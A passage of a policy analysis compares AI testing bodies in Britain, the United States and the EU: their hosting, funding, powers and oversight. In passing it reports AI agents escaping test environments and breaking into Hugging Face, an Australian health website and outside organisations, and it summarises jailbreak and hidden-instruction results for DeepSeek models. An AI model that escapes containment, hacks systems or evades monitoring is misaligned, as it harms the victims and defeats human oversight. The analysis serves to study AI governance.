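The money paid for more staff. An older description on the AI Security Institute (AISI) website puts its technical staff at just over 30, so the team had at least roughly tripled by the time of the accounts. That growth would have been difficult on ordinary civil service pay. AISI's job adverts in 2025 offered senior researchers up to £145,000 a year, about half of it a technical allowance on top of the normal salary. AI companies can pay several times as much, but the allowance narrows the gap enough for someone who already wants to do the work. The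 money also supports work beyond testing. AISI's Alignment Project, which funds outside research on making AI systems behave as intended, announced 60 grants in February 2026, and new partners brought its total funding to £27 million.

Being inside government also makes secret work easier. Kyle's letter lists the defence laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and the wider national security community among the organisations AISI works with. AISI is part of the same government as these organisations. A university or charity could also have staff with security clearance, but it would need a separate agreement with each organisation before they shared much.

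A minister can also make changes quickly. Kyle set up the criminal misuse team without a bill or a public consultation. By comparison, a parliamentary committee that wanted new AI safeguards in November 2026 had to ask for a bill in the next session, which the government might not introduce.

Access to ministers matters most when AISI finds something alarming. On the last weekend of November 2026, it wrote to Burnham about the growing risks from AI. On the Monday, he read parts of the letter aloud to the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of the parliamentary committees. In the passages reported in LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, AISI wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. It believed, though it was highly uncertain, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control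 them. Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and called for an international agreement.

A warning from an outside research institute would probably not have got that far in three days. But Burnham might have acted without the letter. A cyber-attack, which he thought AI tools had enabled, had hit the Department for Work and Pensions at about the same time, and he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that Saturday. The letter did give him an official scientific statement to read out.

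Ministers can also negotiate on the testing body's behalf. When American companies held back new models in the autumn of 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, took the matter up with Washington in meetings that a laboratory director would have struggled to get. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* credits his lobbying for the reversal.

### What AISI gave up

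AISI got all of this from ministers who happened to be interested, and their interest can fade. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister in the Cabinet. A few months later he was "extremely relieved" that he had done it. If he had stuck to his first view, AISI would have had a weaker voice in government through the autumn, with no rule to protect it.

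Control over publication works the same way. The public could read AISI's November letter because the Prime Minister asked AISI to publish it. He wanted people to see the warning, which supported his call for international rules. A prime minister who had just promised voters an AI boom might have kept the letter private.

AISI's parent also speaks for it. When news broke in September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, a Cabinet Office spokesperson responded that Britain had the best-funded and best-resourced institute of its kind in the world, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. In June a minister had told the Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations to get Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, and offered this as proof of how seriously the government took AI security, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief, a website that carries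 parliamentary debates. Both statements may well be accurate, but a government that cites its tester's access as evidence of its own competence has a reason to play down losing that access.

A large ministry can neglect a testing body as well as steer it. DSIT's accounts covered work ranging from broadband to satellites, and they put AISI under an objective called "technology you can trust". The department measured progress on that objective with a single indicator, the share of adults who had recently come across potentially harmful material online. That figure could have stayed the same however well or badly AISI did its work. The move to the Cabinet Office has probably reduced the risk of neglect but increased political attention.

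### Answering to Parliament

Members of Parliament have found AISI hard to reach. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September 2026 to complain that a meeting his committee had requested in July was still unconfirmed after almost two months. The committee needed the meeting to finish an inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce, and the date on offer fell during the party conferences. Byrne wrote that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". He asked for an answer by 15 September and sent a copy to Narayan. AISI does not appear to have published a reply.

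There is an innocent explanation, which is that the committee asked for its meeting in the month when the government abolished AISI's department, and officials lose track of letters during a reorganisation. But that is a drawback of putting the body in a ministry. Parliamentary committees mostly shadow departments, so when a testing body changes department, the MPs who have learned how it works can lose oversight of it. In September Onwurah still chaired the science committee, whose department no longer existed, while Byrne's committee was pursuing a body that belonged to the Cabinet Office. Narayan, the minister they both needed, held posts in two departments.

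The delay doesn't seem to have turned Byrne's committee against AISI. Its November report recognises the institute as an international centre of expertise, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee complained about access to AISI, not the quality of its work.

AISI's director has a line manager, and by convention civil servants give evidence to Parliament on behalf of their ministers. MPs therefore have no sure way to distinguish AISI's view from the government's. An arm's-length body would have its own accounting officer with a formal duty to Parliament.

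Members of both Houses have also asked whether AISI should have legal powers of its own. In July 2025 one member asked the Technology Secretary whether he planned to grant it any. The minister Feryal Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that most AI systems should be "regulated at the point of use" by existing expert regulators. In October the Lords asked whether AISI's advisory role would grow to include binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, described AISI's research, repeated the position on point-of-use regulation and mentioned existing law on data protection, competition and equality. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan repeated that position in April 2026, when he told a questioner that AISI's role was to build an evidence base for government decisions.

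The ministers did not plainly say no in any of these answers, and they avoided the hard case of a general model that could help somebody culture a pathogen. Regulation at the point of use makes sense for an AI tool that reads X-rays, because a medical regulator can check how the tool performs in hospitals. It makes much less sense for the general model, because a criminal won't apply for approval to use it and the best time to find the problem is before the model is released. The ministers said "most" systems and "the vast majority", which leaves room for frontier models to be exceptions, but they did not say who would regulate the exceptions.

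By the autumn of 2026, two parliamentary committees wanted a statutory body to fill that gap. The Joint Committee on Human Rights said that developers deal with AISI voluntarily and that no regulator can test a model before release or block it, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

### Australia's institute

Australia copied Britain's original arrangement. In November 2025 it announced an AI Safety Institute within the Department of Industry, Science and Resources to monitor and test advanced AI and advise the regulators who enforce existing law. The government committed A$29.9 million (about £15 million) to it, which is about what Britain's AISI spends in three months at its average rate under the 2025 settlement.

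A body of that size can't test every frontier model in depth, and it is unclear which developers give it models before release. It has sought help from the UK's AISI instead. Under their May 2026 agreement, the two institutes share research findings, good practice in testing and information on what frontier models can do. The agreement may also lead to staff exchanges. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's description of it doesn't mention access to unreleased models. AISI could tell its Australian partner what it had learned about a model, subject to the developer's confidentiality terms, but that wouldn't let the partner run its own tests.

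Ministers signed the agreement for both sides, Narayan for Britain and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, for Australia. A tester inside a ministry gets its partnerships through ministers, so it can have an international agreement as soon as two politicians want one, but its work abroad then depends partly on how well the two governments get on.

In 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health website and reached private data. The government said it knew of no personal medical records that the agent had accessed and had no evidence of wider damage. It is unclear what part, if any, the institute played in the response. Cyber security agencies and the department that owns the website normally handle such a breach. An institute in an industry department has no obvious role unless someone asks for its help, even though its staff may understand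 the behaviour of AI agents better than anyone else in the government.

The British response to the same incident shows how being near the centre of government might help. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan cited the Australian breach in October 2026 when he announced that his government would develop procedures for incidents involving AI agents, including how to contain them and support the people affected. AISI now sits in the same department as some of the people who would write those procedures. It is not yet clear whether they will give it a defined role.

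### Is closeness worth the risk?

The case for putting the body in a ministry rests on what AISI achieved. It grew quickly, tested dozens of models and got a warning to the Prime Minister in a weekend. A more independent body might have had a statute and a board, but ministers might not have read its annual report.

The argument against putting the body in a ministry is that one minister can redirect what another created. Kyle and Burnham each redirected AISI, within 18 months of each other, but there is no public evidence that either of them harmed its testing. After its name changed, AISI received a four-year budget, hired more staff and continued to study how humans might lose control of AI. After its parent department changed, it received more money and a minister in the Cabinet. Verdict, a trade publication, reported critics' fears that the end of DSIT would weaken the government's focus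 on AI safety. Those fears look exaggerated so far, at least for AISI.

The two changes show how little stood in their way. A minister could tell AISI by letter to stop testing for loss of control, just as Kyle used a letter to give his instruction about open and closed models. No British minister has wanted to do this. But events in the United States show how quickly a testing body can lose its leadership and its freedom to publish when the politics change, and AISI has no more legal protection than its American counterpart.

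Separating AISI from ministers administratively would not be enough to fix this, because ministers can end such a separation whenever they want. In 2025 the UK Space Agency and Building Digital UK, which rolls out broadband, were both executive agencies, which have their own chief executives but no separate statute. The government announced that it would absorb them into DSIT's core, and had done so by April 2026. Their size did not prevent this, although each spent many times AISI's budget in 2025–26 (£756 million and £498 million respectively).

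Distance from ministers also does not by itself prevent conflicts of interest with AI companies. ARIA has an independent board, which AISI lacks, but in September 2026 Onwurah asked the government how Matt Clifford could remain ARIA's chair while taking a senior job at Anthropic, and what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between the two organisations.

A body inside a ministry can be given some independence without a new statute. DSIT's accounts describe two of its parts as "functionally independent" of the department. One was the Government Office for Science, led by the government's chief scientific adviser, which sat inside the ministry but had a recognised right to give its own advice. AISI had no such status. The Cabinet Office could give AISI the same status, along with a published rule that AISI decides when to release its findings, subject only to security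 checks. A later minister could withdraw both, but would have to do so openly and explain why, which Kyle and Burnham did not have to do.

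## What happens when it sits in a standards agency or a security agency?

The United States put its AI testing body in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency best known for weights and measures. NIST, which began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, calibrates instruments and writes technical standards that companies mostly follow by choice. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that gave much of the same work to security officials, including some at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks. The two arrangements have run side by side since then.

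### What companies like about NIST

The Biden administration announced the institute on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley Park summit and two days after President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI. NIST was an easy choice because it had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks that January and its staff knew how to design measurements that other laboratories could reproduce. Speed probably mattered too, since NIST was already part of the Commerce Department, which could open an institute there without waiting for Congress.

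NIST appeals to companies mainly because it has no enforcement powers. The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. NIST only does the measuring. It can't fine a developer that shows it a dangerous model, or recall the model, so the expected cost of enforcement (qS in the decision rule) is close to zero. American law also lets federal laboratories sign research agreements with companies and keep the companies' trade secrets out of public records. A company that sells worldwide would also rather pass one test that many countries accept than a different test in each.

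The price of this arrangement is that NIST can report a dangerous flaw and then watch the company ignore it.

### From safety institute to CAISI

The institute's best early work came in late 2024, after it signed its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Together with the British institute, it tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release and published results on biology, cyber-attacks and software development. To get the weapons expertise it lacked, it set up a taskforce with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health.

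Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The institute survived because the Commerce Department, not the order, had created it. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, dropped "safety" from its name and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He described it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and told it to lead unclassified evaluations of demonstrable risks such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also wanted it to examine foreign AI systems.

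CAISI's publications soon reflected the new mission. In September 2025 CAISI compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those running on American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. These findings are useful and may well be right, but reports in which American products beat Chinese ones are also the easiest for a commerce secretary to publish.

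CAISI's budget has limited what it could do. Assuming a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, its $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. AISI, by comparison, has more than 100 technical staff. CAISI has also lost people, including the director who left within days in April 2026. He had been a researcher at Anthropic, and some officials thought the White House made him resign because of its feud with the company, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

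A few weeks after he left, CAISI seemed to be gaining ground again. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would hand over new models before release so that government scientists could look for security flaws. By 11 May the announcement was gone from the department's website, and officials did not explain why to Reuters, whose story ARY News ran as *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The Journal's sources later said that White House officials had told CAISI to take the page down while they finished the executive order.

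### The order of 2 June 2026, step by step

In late May Trump called off an executive order on AI safety over worries about growth, according to a DIGITIMES headline that accompanies Hsiao (2026), *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. Less than two weeks later he signed an order on AI and security. The Journal report describes it as a win for the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, who both wanted security to count for more in model testing.

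Much of the White House order concerns ordinary cyber defence. It tells agencies to protect their own systems and sets up a clearinghouse, under the Treasury, for government and industry to find and confirm software flaws and distribute patches. Section 3 deals with frontier models and sets a 60-day deadline for three officials: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) acting through the NSA, and the Homeland Security Secretary acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks.

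Under the order, government agencies first build a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures a model's skill at advanced cyber operations. They then set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology assistant, the head of CISA and other defence officials. The order says the government may share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company is not guaranteed to learn why its model was covered.

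The three officials also design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can use it to ask whether a model still in development counts as covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". An earlier draft reportedly set this window at 90 days. The developer can help choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure against it.

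The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to partners, which may be well before the public release. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 March 2027, the government can have it from 30 January. The public might not get it until April, and the government may learn more in the meantime from what the partners find. But the order doesn't guarantee the testers any time after the 30 days.

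The section ends by ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" under its terms. A company can therefore decline to take part, or take part and still release a model that alarmed the NSA. The order's penalties apply only to users, and it directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

| Body | Its part in the order |
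|---|---|
| Treasury | Runs the clearinghouse for software flaws; joint lead on the benchmark and the framework |
| NSA | Joint lead on the benchmark and the framework; its director decides which models are covered |
| CISA | Joint lead on the benchmark and the framework; directs the cyber defence of civilian agencies; advises on which models are covered |
| National Cyber Director | Advises on the benchmark, the framework and which models are covered |
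| NIST | Advises on the benchmark and the framework |
| Department of Justice | Prosecutes people who use AI for hacking |

On 3 August, the first working day after the deadline, the White House said it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework. It kept the text secret and did not say what measures it would use or when companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework tests AI models' hacking ability (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), and it arrived weeks after rogue AI agents had breached several companies.

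### What the order left to CAISI

The order does not mention CAISI. NIST's director advises on the design of the tests, through the Commerce Secretary, but is not among the people the NSA's director must consult about which models are covered. Some officials complained to the Journal that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. In the same week, the White House published a national security memo with a section on AI threats that named security officials but not CAISI.

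Cairncross and others told CAISI to stop publishing until the government had put the order into effect. But the framework was ready in early August, Congress began asking about the missing reports the same month, and in November the Associated Press found that the centre was still not publishing its research. Either the administration thinks it is still implementing the order, or the stated reason for the halt no longer applies.

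CAISI kept evaluating models and coordinating with other agencies in private, but some of its work has also become public. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, released DualChem, the first benchmark from a partnership with the centre that dates from February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions, such as how to synthesise a substance, whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally right about half the time. The best scored about 67%. More worryingly, when models recognised a question as potentially dangerous, they still usually answered it.

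The centre also wrote guidance on AI incidents with the security agencies. The October document contains ten voluntary practices for companies whose agents get past the controls on them during training or testing. For example, a company should confirm that it has contained an agent before letting it resume work. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* names the centre's co-authors as CISA and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, and says that the practices draw on the centre's experience of running secure tests. The NSA evidently still wants the civilian testers' expertise, even though it has a centre of its own.

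NIST, the standards agency, still tests AI, although the unit it set up to examine the most dangerous models has lost much of its public role. In July the agency launched a separate programme that grades models' performance in selected areas on data that only NIST holds, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

### The Super Intelligence Force

The new names date from 29 September 2026, when Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). CAISI became CAISSI. Five days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Clayton had been Director for two months and previously chaired the Securities and Exchange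 Commission, the financial markets regulator.

The Force is a policy coordination committee with no testing laboratory. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, its other leaders are the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the head of the federal personnel office and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. None of them comes from NIST or the Commerce Department. The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and how the federal government should respond. If that period began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

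STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) adds that the Force will look at how companies report breaches and other AI incidents, and at how the government could respond better with the powers it already has. Given that wording, the Force is unlikely to recommend a new legal power to test models. Clayton himself emphasizes the AI race, and told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high."

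CAISSI's reporting line to the White House is unclear. The Associated Press did not name the office that the centre's officials now have to keep informed. Supporters of the change argue that being closer to the President could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, much as AISI gained from being close to Downing Street. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down its findings to please the technology industry. Either outcome would be hard to check, because the reporting line is informal and no published document sets out who can direct the centre's work, or on which matters.

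The June order routes the White House's advice on testing from the chief of staff through the National Cyber Director, and both jobs changed hands within six months of the signing. Cairncross lost his post as director on 19 November, after a week of outages at Microsoft, banks and air traffic control. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, became acting director. The New Republic's *Trump Team Axes Cybersecurity Official at the Worst Time* points out that Cairncross had no cyber experience when he was appointed. RedState's *Resigned or Fired?* (2026) collects conflicting accounts of his departure, and quotes a reporter who attributes the search for his successor to Stephen Miller, the new White House chief of staff.

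On 3 December members of the Force met the companies that had signed the White House accord and set dates for them to hire outside auditors, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

### Which host does the job better?

A security agency knows more about threats than a standards agency does. The NSA knows which kinds of flaws foreign hackers look for and how they get into well-defended networks, so it can judge whether a model would help them with a step they find hard. CAISI's brief since 2025 has been to lead unclassified evaluations, which rules out using that knowledge openly. But the NSA's expertise is in codes and networks. The people who understand nerve agents or pathogens mostly work in the Department of Energy's laboratories or in health agencies, and a security agency would have to borrow them, as NIST did in 2024.

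Test questions can be kept secret without an intelligence agency. Scale withheld DualChem's data so that no model could have seen it, and NIST keeps the data for its July programme private. Classification becomes necessary when a question reveals a real weakness or how an intelligence service learned of it.

Secure buildings and vetted staff should also reduce the chance of a leak, the risk that worries developers most. The order provides for confidentiality, safeguards against insiders and protection of intellectual property. But the NSA has a mixed record of keeping secrets. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the agency, and criminals used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. A collection of model weights would be an even more attractive target than those tools.

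NIST is much better placed than a security agency to publish test results, because a civilian laboratory expects to publish. CAISI could share its findings with the public and other researchers, but analysts told the Journal that this was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control. The NSA does publish advice on good practice, as the October guidance shows, but that is very different from reporting that a named company's model can break into a power station. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". When a model's score is classified, the public has to place that sort of faith in the tester.

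Despite NIST's tradition of openness, a few White House officials were able to stop CAISI's reports, apparently without any change in the law. Publishing is normal in a standards agency, but officials can easily stop it unless the law requires it.

The security agencies' case is weakest on the range of risks they would cover. The order's benchmark measures only cyber skills, and its framework follows from that benchmark. A reasonable defence is that cyber-attacks were the immediate risk, since Anthropic's Mythos had just shown what a model could do, and that a narrow test that works is better than a broad one that never starts. But a body that looks for one danger hires staff and builds tools for that danger. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows the risks to consumers,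 privacy and civil rights. His criticism is fair, but housing the body in NIST only partly answers it. Lutnick had narrowed CAISI's mission to demonstrable security risks a year before the order, and its chemistry work falls within that mission.

A security agency may also want to use the dangerous capability itself. By April 2026 American security agencies had adopted Mythos despite a Pentagon risk label, according to another DIGITIMES headline listed with Hsiao's article. If an NSA tester finds that a model can break into a common type of server, one part of the agency will want the flaw fixed and another may want to exploit it first. NIST doesn't have this conflict because it does no spying.

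OpenAI, at least, has shown that it prefers the standards agency as host. In June it called for CAISI to get more resources and responsibilities, and its executives lobbied officials to preserve the centre's power. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, praised the centre's sophisticated testing and its relationships with the leading companies. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a tester that can't punish it, but it also has a more respectable reason to support CAISI, which had already found real flaws in its products and helped it fix them. Developers worry that national security officials might judge a model too risky and slow its release. The order gives those officials no power to block a release, but a company that wants defence contracts may treat their advice as an instruction.

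Taking part in the framework would be especially awkward for Anthropic, because it would have to give its most valuable unreleased models to the NSA. The NSA is part of the Department of War, which gave the company its risk label and is in a dispute with it. A civilian host should avoid this problem, but the White House's treatment of CAISI's director in April suggests that the dispute affected NIST too.

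The agency that hosts the body affects how long its tests take, since staff who need security clearances take longer to hire. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, doubts that the choice of host solves much. He has warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment and hinder innovation whoever runs it, and he is right about the delay.

Where the tester sits matters most to foreign partners. In November 2024, NIST hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, whose members include Kenya, France and Singapore. A civilian laboratory can share its methods with all of them. The NSA works most closely with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and would struggle to explain a classified benchmark to other countries.

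NIST's links with the NSA have hurt its reputation abroad. In 2006 it approved a method for generating random numbers that NSA staff had helped to write. Encryption depends on such numbers, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 suggested that the NSA had built in a way to defeat the method. NIST told people to stop using it and later withdrew it, but cryptographers in other countries had begun to ask who else had worked on American standards. They could ask the same about an AI test that the NSA designed and nobody outside the government can inspect.

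Close intelligence ties don't guarantee cooperation on AI testing. British and American codebreakers have shared intelligence since the 1940s, yet in September 2026 the White House asked American laboratories to withhold new models from AISI.

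## What happens when the tester is also the regulator?

The British and American testers can't punish the companies they examine. The European Union gave both testing and enforcement to the European Commission, its executive arm. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents from a developer, test its model and ask for changes, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, so by early December there were only four months of evidence.

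### An office inside the Commission

The European Commission (2024) created the AI Office within its department for digital policy, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, and made it subject to that department's annual management plan. The Office therefore resembles AISI in its early days as a directorate, but its powers have a firmer legal basis. The AI Act, which the European Parliament and the member states adopted in 2024, gives the Commission exclusive powers over the makers of general-purpose AI models (Article 88) and requires it to entrust the work to the Office, an arrangement that a commissioner couldn't cancel by letter.

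The Office also has to help AI spread. The European Commission's *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office* refers to a "twin objective" of promoting the uptake of AI and addressing the risks of certain uses. The Office's six units include one for safety, one for regulation and compliance, and one for innovation. According to a 2024 Commission release, republished by the transatlantic business group EACCNY, the innovation unit's job is to stimulate the uptake of AI through a network of innovation hubs and new "AI Factories".

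Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament in June 2026 that the Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them worked in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. An AFP report from October, published in The New Indian Express as *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, puts the total at around 125. The safety unit is less than half the size of AISI's technical team. The Office has found it hard to recruit, and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* counts well over 100 separate responsibilities for its staff.

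The Office gets its money through its parent department, so its budget is hard to compare with AISI's £60 million a year. One visible item is a 2025 tender in which the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, in separate lots for risks such as cyber-attacks and loss of control.

### The powers, in the order of use

Companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data (Article 53). Under Article 55, providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the models, including by attacking them, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations (Article 51). The Commission's list of large-scale harms is much longer than the American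 order's single benchmark for hacking. It covers biological, chemical and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence, manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

If the Office suspects that a company has underrated its model's ability to help with cyber-attacks, it can start with an informal dialogue. Under Article 91, the Commission can then require documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

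If the documents are insufficient, Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model itself. The Commission can ask for access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing. Source code is the program that builds or runs a model, which is different from the weights. Article 92 doesn't mention the weights, a version with the safeguards off, or the chain of thought. The Office could argue that "appropriate technical means" covers all of them, but a company could dispute that, and no court has yet decided the question.

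After an evaluation, the Commission can use Article 93 to ask the company to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk. As a last resort, it can ask the company to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding instead of taking further action.

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent, the maximum would exceed €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. A company can be fined for breaching its duties, ignoring a request to provide information or take measures, or refusing access to a model.

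### Can the Office reach a model before its release?

AISI does its most useful work before a model goes on sale, and it is unclear whether the AI Office could force a company to allow testing that early. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but lawyers are less sure. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the Act is product legislation, which depends on concepts such as "placing on the market". He sees no clear consensus on how the powers apply to a model still in testing.

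The Commission disagrees. It says the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. If that is right, the Office could check an unreleased model for compliance. But four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, made a narrower claim to AFP, saying the Commission could enforce the law from the testing phase if a provider lost control of a model in a way that affected the EU's internal market. That would cover an agent that escaped and attacked a European company. It would not obviously cover models that have yet to cause such an incident, which are the ones a pre-deployment tester most wants to examine.

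The power to restrict a model's sale also does little about accidents in a developer's own laboratory. An agent running in California can break into a server in Munich whether or not its maker sells the model in Germany. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a company can answer a restriction by saying it has shut the model down and moved on to another. He suggests that regulators specify other remedies, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its developer fixes the problem.

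### August to December 2026

The Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of getting its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said one set, on safety, went to about ten companies with the most advanced models and another, on copyright and training data, went to about twenty. OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. In the safety requests, the Office asked how companies protected their models, allowed outsiders to test them and monitored them after release. The Commission enclosed guidance on carrying out an external evaluation.

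The documents were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's rules for finished AI systems, a company can ignore a simple request, but it can be fined if it answers and misleads the Office. Mondaq, however, describes requests to model providers under Article 91 as legally binding.

The second round concerned the summer's accidents. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic's models had gained access to three outside organisations. The Office wrote to both companies after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in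 *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, writes that it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that both companies' replies arrived on 24 November.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, citing people familiar with the matter. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

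| Power | Article | Public record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Require documents and information | 91 | In use since August |
| Evaluate a model | 92 | No known use |
| Appoint outside experts for an evaluation | 92 | No known use |
| Request measures from a company | 93 | No known use |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 93 | No known use |
| Fine a model provider | 101 | No known use |

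The Office may not yet have been ready to use Article 92. In September the Commission was still building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It had also only recently appointed the lead scientific adviser to support testing, a post it announced in 2024.

Some of the missing expertise may come from the 60 independent experts the Commission appointed to the scientific panel in June 2026. Members can't work for a model provider or have a contract with one, and they must publish their interests, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU (Article 90), and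 an alert can lead to an evaluation. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page records that the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. No alert has become public, but members have signed confidentiality declarations, so outsiders might not hear of one straight away.

Most of the leading developers have also signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that sets out how a company can meet its legal duties. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral among the signatories. Meta refused to sign when the code came out, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must find another way to show that it meets them.

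### Does legal power secure access?

People who favour compulsory testing predict that a legal power will give the tester access to a model whether or not the company agrees. Anthropic's Mythos is a poor test of this prediction because of the dates involved, although it looks like a good one.

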